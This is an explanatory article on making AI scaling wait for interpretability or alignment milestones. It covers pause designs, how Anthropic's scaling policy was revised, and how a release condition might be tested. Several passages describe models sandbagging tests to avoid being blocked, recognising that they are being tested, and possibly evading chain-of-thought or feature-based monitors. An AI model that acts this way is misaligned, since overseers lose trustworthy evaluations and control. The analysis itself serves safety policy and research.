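# Making AI capability scaling wait for interpretability or alignment milestones

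## What does it mean to make scaling wait for a safety milestone?

AI developers make their models more capable mainly by training them with more computing power, more data and better methods. Some researchers, and lately some developers, have proposed a rule that nobody may train a more capable model until research has shown that the existing ones reliably do what people intend, or until researchers can explain how they work. Nobody would know at the start how long this stop would last or how much it would cost, because the research might succeed next year, in twenty years or never. Companies often delay products for safety reasons, but they usually have some idea of how long the delay will last.

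### How models become more capable

Capability scaling means making AI models more capable through more computing power, more data, better training methods or longer training. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* lists training data, computation and improved algorithms as the three main ingredients of predictable progress.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a stretch of text or code. The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A training program compares this prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right token slightly more probable. It repeats this over a very large body of text. Developers then draw out latent abilities from pretraining, for example through reinforcement learning,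 in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to OpenAI's post *Perplexity and Intelligence*, it was not at all clear in advance which abilities would emerge as prediction improved. This unpredictability is one reason proposals for a stop so often concern pretraining.

No programmer writes these abilities into the model. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, quotes his co-founder Chris Olah, who says such systems are "grown more than they are built". The developer sets the conditions for growth and ends up with vast tables of numbers that produce the abilities, without it being clear how. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. Amodei compares its goal to an MRI scan that would reveal a tendency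 to deceive or to seek power.

Alignment is the degree to which a model's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Proposals tend to mention alignment and interpretability together, but a model can have one without the other. A model might be well aligned without anyone being able to prove it. Researchers might also understand a model thoroughly and find that its aims are bad. A rule that required only understanding would then let the developer go ahead with a model it knew to be dangerous.

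### The five parts of a gate

A gate is a rule that forbids a specified step in capability until the developer meets a stated condition. Whoever writes a gate must decide what triggers it, which activity stops, what must happen before work resumes, who judges whether that has happened, and what to do if it never does. A hypothetical example shows how these decisions interact.

Suppose a developer called Larch has a model called Larch 5. The trigger, meaning the measurement or event that brings the gate into force, is a test. An outside laboratory gives each new Larch model ten tasks that a program would need to master to copy itself onto rented servers and keep running there. The gate comes into force if a model can do at least eight of the ten, succeeding at each in at least four out of five attempts. Larch 5 reaches this threshold in March.

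Larch must now stop pretraining any model with more computing power than Larch 5 took, and stop further reinforcement learning on Larch 5 itself. A ban on larger pretraining runs alone would leave an obvious loophole. OpenAI argues for next-token prediction accuracy as a measure that companies could share, but acknowledges that written step-by-step reasoning drastically increased what models could do without improving that accuracy at all.

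The release condition is what Larch must show before the gate opens again. Outside researchers train ten copies of Larch 5 to pursue ten different hidden aims, mix them with ten untouched copies and give all twenty to Larch's interpretability team. Working only from the models' internal computations, the team must name the hidden aim in nine of the ten altered copies and raise no false alarm about the rest. An auditor whom Larch does not pay judges the result. Amodei describes a similar exercise at Anthropic, in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

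By September the team has found four of the ten aims. It finds seven the following March, and seven again the September after that. Larch can't tell from these results when the team will find a ninth, or whether it ever will. Larch's founders could have written into the rule that the stop continues, that it lapses after two years, or that a weaker condition replaces it, such as constant monitoring of the model at work, but they didn't specify anything. So eighteen months in, the board has to choose while rivals sell better models, and someone might argue that the rule only ever meant to require seven out of ten.

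Who should act as judge is just as unsettled in practice. 80,000 Hours (2026), a nonprofit that produces research and podcasts on AI risk, complains that each company currently sets its own limits, evaluates its own models and can change the limits whenever it likes. Amodei has since suggested giving part of this job to a public body. Diario TI reports in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* that his outline for legislation would have a qualified agency set capability thresholds and would bar companies from training or deploying models beyond them without matching gains in safety. He gave no values for the thresholds. The same legislation would require risk reports, and the blogger Zvi asks in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* who decides what they must contain and whether they are good enough.

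### What carries on during a stop

Making scaling wait for a safety milestone would leave existing models available. 80,000 Hours points out that if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, people could keep using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as they do today, businesses could find new uses for them, and researchers could continue studying them.

Safety research also has to continue during the stop, since the stop is meant to give it more time. This makes the rule harder to write, because it must distinguish work that makes models safer from work that makes them more capable. Joe Carlsmith notes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that the most extreme proposals, which would shut down nearly all AI development indefinitely, avoid this difficulty by giving up the safety research too.

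Small experiments fall on both sides of that line. A researcher may need to train a small model to try out a new way of reading its computations, and few people would want to forbid this. But the same small model can be used to test a more efficient training method, and a developer that collected such methods during the stop would advance rapidly once scaling resumed. A rule can cap each experiment's computing power or restrict its purpose. Amodei's proposed limit on AI systems that build their successors restricts purpose. According to Diario TI, for an initial 60 to 90 days a company could not use a much more capable new model to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work. Purpose is harder to inspect than computing power, so such a restriction probably needs someone inside the company to check it.

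### Four kinds of stop

People use "pause" for rules that share little except that training stops. Four of these rules differ mainly in how the pause ends.

| Rule | What starts it | What ends it | Length, seen from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause of fixed length | A date | Another date | Known |
| Capability trigger with listed safeguards | A dangerous test result | Evidence that the safeguards are in place | Roughly predictable |
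| Stop until researchers understand the models | A date or a test result | A research result | Unknown |
| Permanent ban | A law or treaty | Nothing | Unlimited |

The best-known proposal for a fixed-length pause is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures. It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The pause was meant to be "verifiable", but Fortune (2023) noted that the letter did not explain how verification would work. During the six months, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also said that powerful systems should be developed only once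 people are confident that the risks are manageable. But it made neither standard a condition for ending the pause, so a laboratory could have resumed training in September 2023 and still have honoured the six-month request, even if the experts had produced nothing.

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and other AI ethics researchers objected that the letter focused on hypothetical future threats and neglected the present misuse of AI, according to The Indian Express. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, criticises the proposed pause for a different reason. He says it made little sense at the time because nobody could say how to use the extra months. He argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.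 He thinks an extra year or two spent on the models of 2026, by contrast, could greatly reduce the risk.

The second kind of rule, often called a conditional pause, rests on much the same idea. Development continues until tests show that a model has reached a set level of danger, then stops until the developer can show that the harm will not follow. Several developers have published responsible scaling policies of this kind, which link a model's capabilities to required safeguards. Because the stop comes later, safety researchers get more powerful models to work on, and society gains practice in handling weaker systems first. The stop may also last longer, since the public and politicians should be more willing to accept a long one after seeing clear evidence of danger. A conditional pause is also easier to agree on, because most people can accept that nobody should build a very dangerous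 system, and no company has to give up anything it is already doing.

An unconditional pause is simpler to explain and harder to game than a conditional one, and it doesn't depend on a trigger that might fail. 80,000 Hours reports that researchers have caught models deliberately doing badly on tests when they worked out that a high score would keep them from release. A model that hides its abilities in this way may never set off the trigger. Even when the trigger works, the dangerous model already exists by then, and someone could steal it. Setting the threshold well below the point of real danger reduces both problems, but it means stopping sooner and giving up some of the time with powerful models that made the conditional pause attractive.

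A law that lets an agency block training beyond a threshold until safety catches up is a conditional pause for any company it blocks, even if its author calls it something else. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, prefers to speak of "pacing". He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

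The third kind of rule makes scaling wait for a discovery instead of a list of safeguards. OpenAI has proposed that developers share limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. Another example is the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI that would far surpass human abilities). A signatory writing in Asia Times presents it as a global ban, in contrast to the temporary pause of 2023. But the ban is still a gate, even if its supporters expect to wait a very long time, because the text allows it to end once there is broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely and controllably, along with strong public support.

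A permanent ban has no release condition. It also has to cover more than the other rules, because chips and algorithms keep improving, and each year a smaller computer is enough to train a model of a given power. Either inspectors have to monitor ever smaller computers, or the ban has to include research on training methods and chip design.

### Engineering milestones and research milestones

Of the five parts of a gate, the release condition most affects how burdensome the rule is, because it determines whether the stop lasts weeks or decades. A badly chosen trigger starts the stop too early or too late.

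Some conditions are engineering tasks. A developer that must protect its weights from theft knows roughly what to do: restrict access, isolate the machines, hire specialists and pay outsiders to attempt a break-in. Developers also know roughly how to build filters that block requests for help with a biological weapon. Such projects run late and sometimes fail, but managers can split them into steps, add staff and estimate a date. When Anthropic put off its next pretraining run in November 2026 to improve security and alignment, it could say the delay would last at least six weeks, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

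Understanding a model takes research. More money and people raise the chance of success, but nobody can list the remaining steps because some depend on ideas nobody has had yet. Even Amodei, an enthusiast with a large research team, gives widely spread dates in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, where he sets Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027 and bets on a dependable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Anthropic also plans for a range of possibilities, from safety problems being easy to solve to safe systems being extremely difficult to build.

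With a condition of this sort, the third kind of rule can turn into any of the others. The stop would be shorter than the one in the 2023 letter if the result arrived within a month, but it would become a permanent ban that nobody voted for if the result never arrived. 80,000 Hours likes the logic of checkpoints because the slowdown lasts only as long as it needs to, and a company that can prove its case at once faces barely any delay. Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2023 that Congress could slow AI down by demanding a level of interpretability that no major system could meet, since the developers "don't know how to do it yet". He acknowledged that meeting it might not be possible at all.

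It would be easier to require only that a model behave well in tests, but a deceptive model would behave well too. Amodei compares this method to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking him. The concern has become less hypothetical because, according to 80,000 Hours, testers found that Astra, a model OpenAI released in 2026, could tell around half the time that it was in a test. 80,000 Hours concludes that today's safety tests are not good enough to support a system of checkpoints. A developer can meet the easier condition on a schedule but learns little by doing so, and nobody can schedule when a condition worth having will be met.

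The release condition is also hard to write down. Amodei opposed legally requiring companies to run interpretability checks, at least at that stage, because he thought the practice was too undeveloped for anyone to know what a law should require. A legislature that wanted such a gate today would have to set the release condition before researchers agree on what a successful check looks like, or leave it blank for the judge to fill in later.

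## Have AI developers ever promised to stop until a model is understood?

Between 2023 and 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published policies that could have stopped work on a dangerous model, but none of them made scaling wait until researchers understood the models. Anthropic came closest in 2023, when it promised to stop scaling whenever its safety measures fell behind and suggested that the measures for its most dangerous future models might include an interpretability result. It never made that suggestion a rule, and in February 2026 it withdrew the promise to stop.

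### The promise of September 2023

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call the policy the first of its kind and count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. The first version covered only catastrophes that an AI model directly causes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (Anthropic, 2023).

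The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the levels that biology laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its models of 2023 at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to act on its own. Each level came with safety measures, and a model could not move up until the measures for the next level were ready. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic wrote that perhaps the most notable part of its policy was the commitment to pause scaling, or delay new models, "whenever our scaling capability outstrips our ability to comply" with the procedures for a level. It added that it was adopting these rules unilaterally.

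This was a conditional pause, and how hard it would be to end depended on the safety measures each level required. The ASL-3 measures were mostly engineering work, such as protecting the model's weights from theft. But when Anthropic announced the policy, it wrote that the ASL-4 measures might depend on unsolved research problems, such as using interpretability to demonstrate that a model was unlikely to behave catastrophically. If Anthropic had adopted that requirement, an ASL-4 model would have triggered a pause of unknown length.

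But Anthropic had only said "may", and it put off writing the ASL-4 measures, promising to do so before it reached ASL-3. In March 2025 it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below, because, it said, dangerous capabilities do not emerge in neat groups. It put its ASL-3 protections into effect two months later. The policy kept ASL-4 as a name for stricter standards, but Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had still not clearly defined those standards when it removed them in 2026.

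### Different rules for theft, misuse and misalignment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the second version of the policy, opened with a broad promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, opened with the same sentence. In both versions, Anthropic's specific obligations under that promise depended on the type of danger.

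The measures against theft and misuse were concrete. Anthropic (2026) still lists its October 2024 plans on its policy page. To protect model weights, it would require more than one person to approve access, sweep its offices for listening devices and plant fake weights as bait for intruders. To prevent misuse, it planned to filter requests and answers in real time, check them more slowly with other models afterwards, and respond quickly to new jailbreaks (prompts that get around the safeguards). The clearest instruction to halt training also concerned theft. If a model needed stronger security, Anthropic would pause pretraining any equally capable model until that security was in place.

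Anthropic set looser requirements for misalignment. They applied once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, a threshold it called AI R&D-4. Anthropic then had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most pressing risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had mitigated them. The case could have drawn on interpretability, but it could equally have rested on good behaviour in tests or on monitoring that would catch bad behaviour in time. Anthropic would decide whether the case was good enough.

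So no version of the policy up to 2025 required evidence that anyone understood a model. The requirements about misalignment were also its newest and least tested part. Anthropic's first version included a more direct trigger, a set of tests for whether a model could copy itself and survive on its own, much like the one in the Larch example. In 2024 the company turned this trigger into a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would run further tests and speed up its preparations, but it would not automatically move to stricter rules, because it had come to think that such abilities, at the level it first had in mind, did not warrant them.

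The 2024 version of the policy also dropped other fixed numbers. The 2023 version had required Anthropic's testers to spend 1% of a model's training compute on drawing out its abilities, and to leave a sixfold buffer, so that even a model trained with six times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would stay below the next threshold. The 2024 version required only a reasonable effort and an informal forecast. Anthropic explained that the science of testing was too immature to support a precise buffer. In a review of the policy's first year, it also admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model could do. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal, and they probably were minor. But a policy that relies on test results can't be more reliable than the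 tests, and Anthropic was in effect saying that it could not yet measure how close its models were to the next threshold.

Anthropic also narrowed the security requirement on 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, by excluding sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. The reason given in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that the weapons risk came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and the few employees who might be able to steal a model hardly changed it. That may well be right, but the change also made it easier for Anthropic to meet its own deadline, and outsiders could not tell how much that mattered to the decision.

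### The case for stopping by policy

Holden Karnofsky named promises of this sort "if-then commitments", the term now usually used for them. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, he describes them as promises that if a model has a given capability, the developer will have given safeguards in place, delaying the model if necessary. In one of his examples, the developer of a model that could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction would have to make sure that no user could easily get that help from it.

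Karnofsky supported responsible scaling policies as a compromise with people who were less worried about the danger than he was. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he wrote that if it were all up to him, the world would pause at once. He was less certain about a partial pause, which some developers would ignore.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that anyone who calls for a pause presumably has some idea of what would have to happen before work resumed, and should ask for that condition to be written into responsible scaling policies (RSPs). On this view, the condition for resuming is the most useful part of a call for a pause. Scaling could continue while tests showed that models were too weak to cause a catastrophe. After that, a developer would have to show that a stronger model was safe.

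Hubinger is right that a pause needs a release condition, or at least a decision about what happens without one. But people who write a policy for resuming work usually assume that it will resume. If the condition proves impossible, or takes thirty years to meet, the company will be under great pressure to settle for something easier, as Larch's board was. A company that took the danger seriously would have to accept that the pause might never end. Someone outside the company would also have to decide whether work could resume, because a company that wants to resume is a poor judge of that. Hubinger's advice also depended on somebody putting a demanding condition into a policy, and in Anthropic's policy the place for that condition was ASL-4.

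### Ways out if a rival goes ahead

All three companies also kept some freedom to relax their rules in response to competitors. Anthropic's 2023 version allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor were scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it. Anthropic widened the exception in 2024. Under the later wording, quoted by Williams and Freund, it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then have to put serious effort into persuading the US government to act. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers of the policy seem not to have noticed it.

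OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, tracks dangerous capabilities in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Under the April 2025 revision, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, so the framework could stop training at that level. The same revision explicitly added an exception under which OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and it would keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

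Those conditions have some value, particularly the public acknowledgement. But OpenAI would judge all of them itself, and a single careless competitor is enough to raise the question.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework dealt with deception more directly than OpenAI's main tables did. The company looked for models whose reasoning might let them undermine human control. As a first safeguard, it proposed chain-of-thought monitoring, an automatic check of the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. It acknowledged that a model might one day scheme in ways this monitoring could not detect, but said only that further safeguards might be needed and that research on them was under way. Interpretability would matter most in that case, but the framework did not commit the company to wait for it. Google DeepMind also presented some of its safeguards as recommendations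 for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on what others did. Anthropic took a similar position a year later.

### What Anthropic removed in February 2026

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It admitted that ruling out a crossing with confidence was becoming harder and depended on judgements more subjective than it would like. On 24 February, version 3.0 of the RSP removed the threshold and the promise of an affirmative case that was tied to it.

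The timing suggests that Anthropic may have moved the threshold because it was about to cross it, but doesn't prove that was the reason. Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 the same day.

The larger change was that Anthropic no longer promised in its opening to withhold a model, whatever other developers did, until the risk was acceptable. It also stopped specifying safeguards two levels ahead, because it now considered lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". Instead, it set out separately what it would do regardless of its competitors and what it thought every frontier developer should do, covering the same four capabilities in each part.

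| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its existing ASL-3 protections or better | A strong argument that users and thieves will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping experts to make new and far deadlier ones | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers | The same argument to a higher standard, probably with security against theft by states |
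| Sabotage by an AI system with access to sensitive assets | Report on the systems' abilities and behaviour, how it monitors them, and the overall risk | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely |
| Automating research, above all AI research | Security projects, records of all critical development work, alignment assessments and published reports | A strong argument that neither states nor insiders can misuse the models, and that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own |

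The recommendations in the last column come closest to the old promise, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It expects to keep meeting those for known weapons and for sabotage, but doesn't guarantee it. The column doesn't mention interpretability. Anthropic says the argument about sabotage would likely include evidence that models lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage, but doesn't specify where that evidence would come from.

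Anthropic added two documents, a Frontier Safety Roadmap and a Risk Report. The roadmap sets public goals with dates, which Anthropic stresses are not hard commitments. In the Risk Report, due every three to six months, the company assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that danger. If Anthropic defends going ahead largely by arguing that rivals' models are already dangerous, the report must be approved by both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board.

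The roadmap sets research goals that Anthropic can miss without having to stop scaling. In February 2026, for example, it set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders who discover them. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by January 2027, but warned that progress on a research problem is hard to predict. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

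### The cases in which Anthropic would still wait

The commitments in version 3.0's appendix on competitors depend on whether a model is "highly capable", which in that version meant able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic promises to delay in two situations.

In the first case, Anthropic has built or is about to build such a model and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon do the same. It will then hold back until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make that argument too. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If only one competitor has found a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost,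 Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The appendix contains no promise for the case in which Anthropic and a careless rival are close together. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for, so the appendix omits the very case that prompted the rewrite. Even the first promise is more limited than the 2023 policy, which allowed a stop to last as long as the safety work took. A stop can now last no longer than Anthropic's lead, even if the work is far from finished.

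Anthropic's main reason is that the risk depends on what every developer does. If it paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and promote good practice. Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, led the work on version 3.0 and defended it at length. According to Williams and Freund, he argued that sufficient regulation looked unlikely and described how much effort even the ASL-3 protections had taken. He also thought that nobody could currently reach the highest level on the security scale Anthropic uses, which comes from the research organisation RAND.

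The other main reason is honesty. If crossing a threshold means a very expensive safeguard or a halt, a company has a motive to decide that its model hasn't crossed it. Removing that penalty should make it easier to admit that a model is dangerous. The argument has some merit, since AI R&D-4 has become harder to judge and this kind of pressure could bias such a judgement. But the same argument would apply to any requirement to stop or add safeguards where the company assesses its own model, and the requirement could stay if someone without that motive made the assessment.

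### Was it a broken promise?

Part of the argument since February has been about what Anthropic originally promised. Karnofsky acknowledged that the biggest change in version 3.0 was the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause as needed to keep risks low. But the commitment was more than implied in 2023, when Anthropic explicitly described it to the British government as a unilateral commitment to pause. However, the policy had included the exception for competitors since its first version. Williams and Freund conclude that the commitment was always conditional, but that Anthropic let people believe it was binding and failed to correct them, which seems a fair reading of the texts.

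They began with a negative view of the rewrite and ended up fairly positive. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise, paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise but used its exception when the time came, which would have tempted Anthropic to play down the extra risk it was adding. They prefer the third option, which was to drop the promise and explain why. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

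Their criticisms are still substantial. A company that breaks a promise to pause attracts scrutiny and perhaps regulation, but one that releases a model after publishing a report that calls the risk unacceptable will probably attract much less. A pause would also have shown governments that a leading developer took the danger seriously enough to lose money over it. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules, and they think Anthropic could have made more unilateral promises, such as minimum staffing for its roadmap goals. They add that if the problem really is one of collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has.

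They also say that Anthropic's old policy began with a high standard, which it could lower if competitors did not match it, while the new policy begins with a lower standard, which Anthropic raises only if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two policies might produce the same behaviour in a race, but Anthropic no longer has to justify going ahead. Instead, somebody else has to show that the conditions for waiting hold.

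Anthropic first replied to its readers in April, in version 3.1, which made explicit that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. In the added passage, the company says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. Anthropic called this a clarification, which is accurate because any company is free to stop work on its own product. Being free to pause doesn't commit Anthropic to pausing, so outsiders have nothing to hold it to.

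The dispute continued in October 2026. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included the abandoned commitments in a list of reasons to doubt what Anthropic stood for. Amodei answered with a list that included support for California's AI safety law, a delay to the Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Zvi accepts that these choices cost Anthropic a good deal, though he thinks circumstances forced several of them. They are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for its principles, but they do not bind it to do so at a point fixed in advance.

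### The rule now in force

The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. It still separates the company's own plans from its recommendations and still includes all three promises about competitors. Two of the four revisions since February, including this one, changed the definition of when AI is automating AI research, a threshold that Anthropic says "has proven difficult to operationalize".

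A developer can now cross that threshold if its models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if progress doubles in speed. The doubling is measured against both the progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI began to contribute. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in an ordinary year, which multiplies effective compute by 9. Two such years multiply it by 81, so a developer whose progress had doubled in speed would achieve an 81-fold increase in a single year. The doubling counts only if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend looks likely to speed up further. If AI were merely making up for a slowdown elsewhere, so that overall progress stayed constant, the threshold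 would not apply.

This is careful, but people with full access to the evidence still disagreed about it. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

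On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on any model it already had. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, but that readers cannot check the forecast because Anthropic did not name the future models in the filing or say how much acceleration it expects from them.

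No such threshold existed four years ago. Anthropic has now reached one, so it must carry out the plans in the last row of the table, which include the policy's only explicit mention of interpretability. It must systematically assess its models' alignment, "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability", which tries to trace how particular computations inside a model produce its behaviour. It must also publish noteworthy findings, with review by at least one outside expert. The policy does not require the assessment to reach a particular result, or forbid the next training run if the findings are bad.

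Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows what such an assessment looks like. It argues through a series of claims that misaligned models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. One claim is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic has failed to notice. Anthropic supports this claim partly with experience of earlier models and partly with its alignment tests. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

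The threshold would compel a delay as well only if one of the appendix's conditions held, such as clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a comparable model. Anthropic has nevertheless chosen to postpone its next pretraining run from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. This is closer to an open-ended stop than anything the policy now requires, although Anthropic itself judges whether it has made enough progress to end the delay.

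## What would count as showing that a model is understood?

A gate that binds a developer more tightly than Anthropic's delay has to specify beforehand what evidence would open it. Several people and companies have tried to describe such evidence for interpretability or alignment, and most say their attempts are unfinished.

A useful release condition has to meet at least four requirements. First, whoever sets it should state it before anyone runs the test, because a developer that has already seen its results will be tempted to settle for them, as Larch might settle for seven hidden aims out of ten. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026 to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", a condition that any amount of new evidence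 would meet.

Someone outside the company should also have enough access to repeat the work and check the result. The condition should be hard to meet by optimising for the test, since people who work towards a measurement often improve it without improving what it is meant to measure. Finally, the evidence has to be relevant to the next model. Larch studies Larch 5, but it wants permission to train Larch 6, which doesn't exist yet and may be better at hiding things.

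### Testing the developer's understanding

Evan Hubinger proposed one such condition in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (March 2023). He suggested judging how well a developer understands "what sort of model they got and why they got it", but did not say who should do the judging. The test would cover one model and the training that produced it.

Hubinger accepted behavioural tests of capabilities. If a developer suspects that a model is hiding an ability, it can train the model directly on the task, rewarding success and penalising failure until the ability shows. This doesn't work for alignment, because a deceptive model that behaves well already receives full reward, so the training has nothing to correct. He returned to the distinction that July in *When can we trust model evaluations?* If he is right, behavioural tests may be good enough for a gate's trigger but not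 for its release condition.

He also thought that checking a model for deception could be harder than preventing it, because the checker faces a capable adversary trying to escape notice. He feared that if the industry defined safety by behavioural tests, it might become nearly impossible to get companies to work on deception.

Hubinger wanted a test of understanding that would accept any good explanation, whether it came from interpretability or from knowledge of the training process. The explanation would have to be deep enough to catch dangerous failures, and the standard would rise as models became more capable. He admitted nobody knew how to build such a test, and reviewed three existing techniques to show what was missing.

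One was causal scrubbing, in which researchers say which parts of a model produce some behaviour, then replace the activity in all the other parts with activity from unrelated inputs. If the behaviour survives, the explanation passes. But an explanation that said every part of the model matters would also pass, because there would be nothing left to replace. In the comments, a reader described experiments at Redwood Research, the nonprofit behind the method, that penalise large explanations and let an adversary look for important parts that the explanation leaves out.

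Another was the auditing game, an exercise with planted flaws like the one Amodei described at Anthropic. Hubinger thought this measured how good the tools were more than how well anyone understood a particular model, although it could be part of a larger test.

The last technique was to have the developer predict how its model would behave in new situations. A developer could cheat by training a similar model and watching what it does, which wouldn't explain the model's behavior. Testers also can't stage some situations. For instance, a model might misbehave only after it sees the factors of a number too large for any present computer to factor.

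Hubinger later suggested an easier but still demanding standard that would require a developer to explain each failure after it happened. This only works if the early failures are small enough to survive. For the dangerous cases, he wanted a guarantee about the worst thing a model might do, because a good average score on a set of test questions has the same weakness as behavioural testing.

### Reading a model's features

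*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In 2024 Anthropic published three sketches of safety cases for a hypothetical model so capable that its developer could not rule out sabotage. The one that relies on interpretability is probably the most concrete description so far of how research on a model's internal computations could meet a condition for proceeding.

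At every step, a model's internal activity is a long list of numbers that mean little to a person. A sparse autoencoder, which is a second, smaller network, converts this list into a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a city or a programming error. The developer in Anthropic's sketch lists concepts related to sabotage, including deception and secret agendas, and looks for features that match them. A weaker AI model labels the features, and researchers note which ones activate when they instruct or push the main model to misbehave.

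Staff then sort the suspicious features by level of concern. A feature for deception is of moderate concern, because it also activates during harmless work such as writing a crime novel. A feature for intending to carry out a harmful plan is of high concern, and if it activates while the model is in use, the system ends the session. If this happens more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one.

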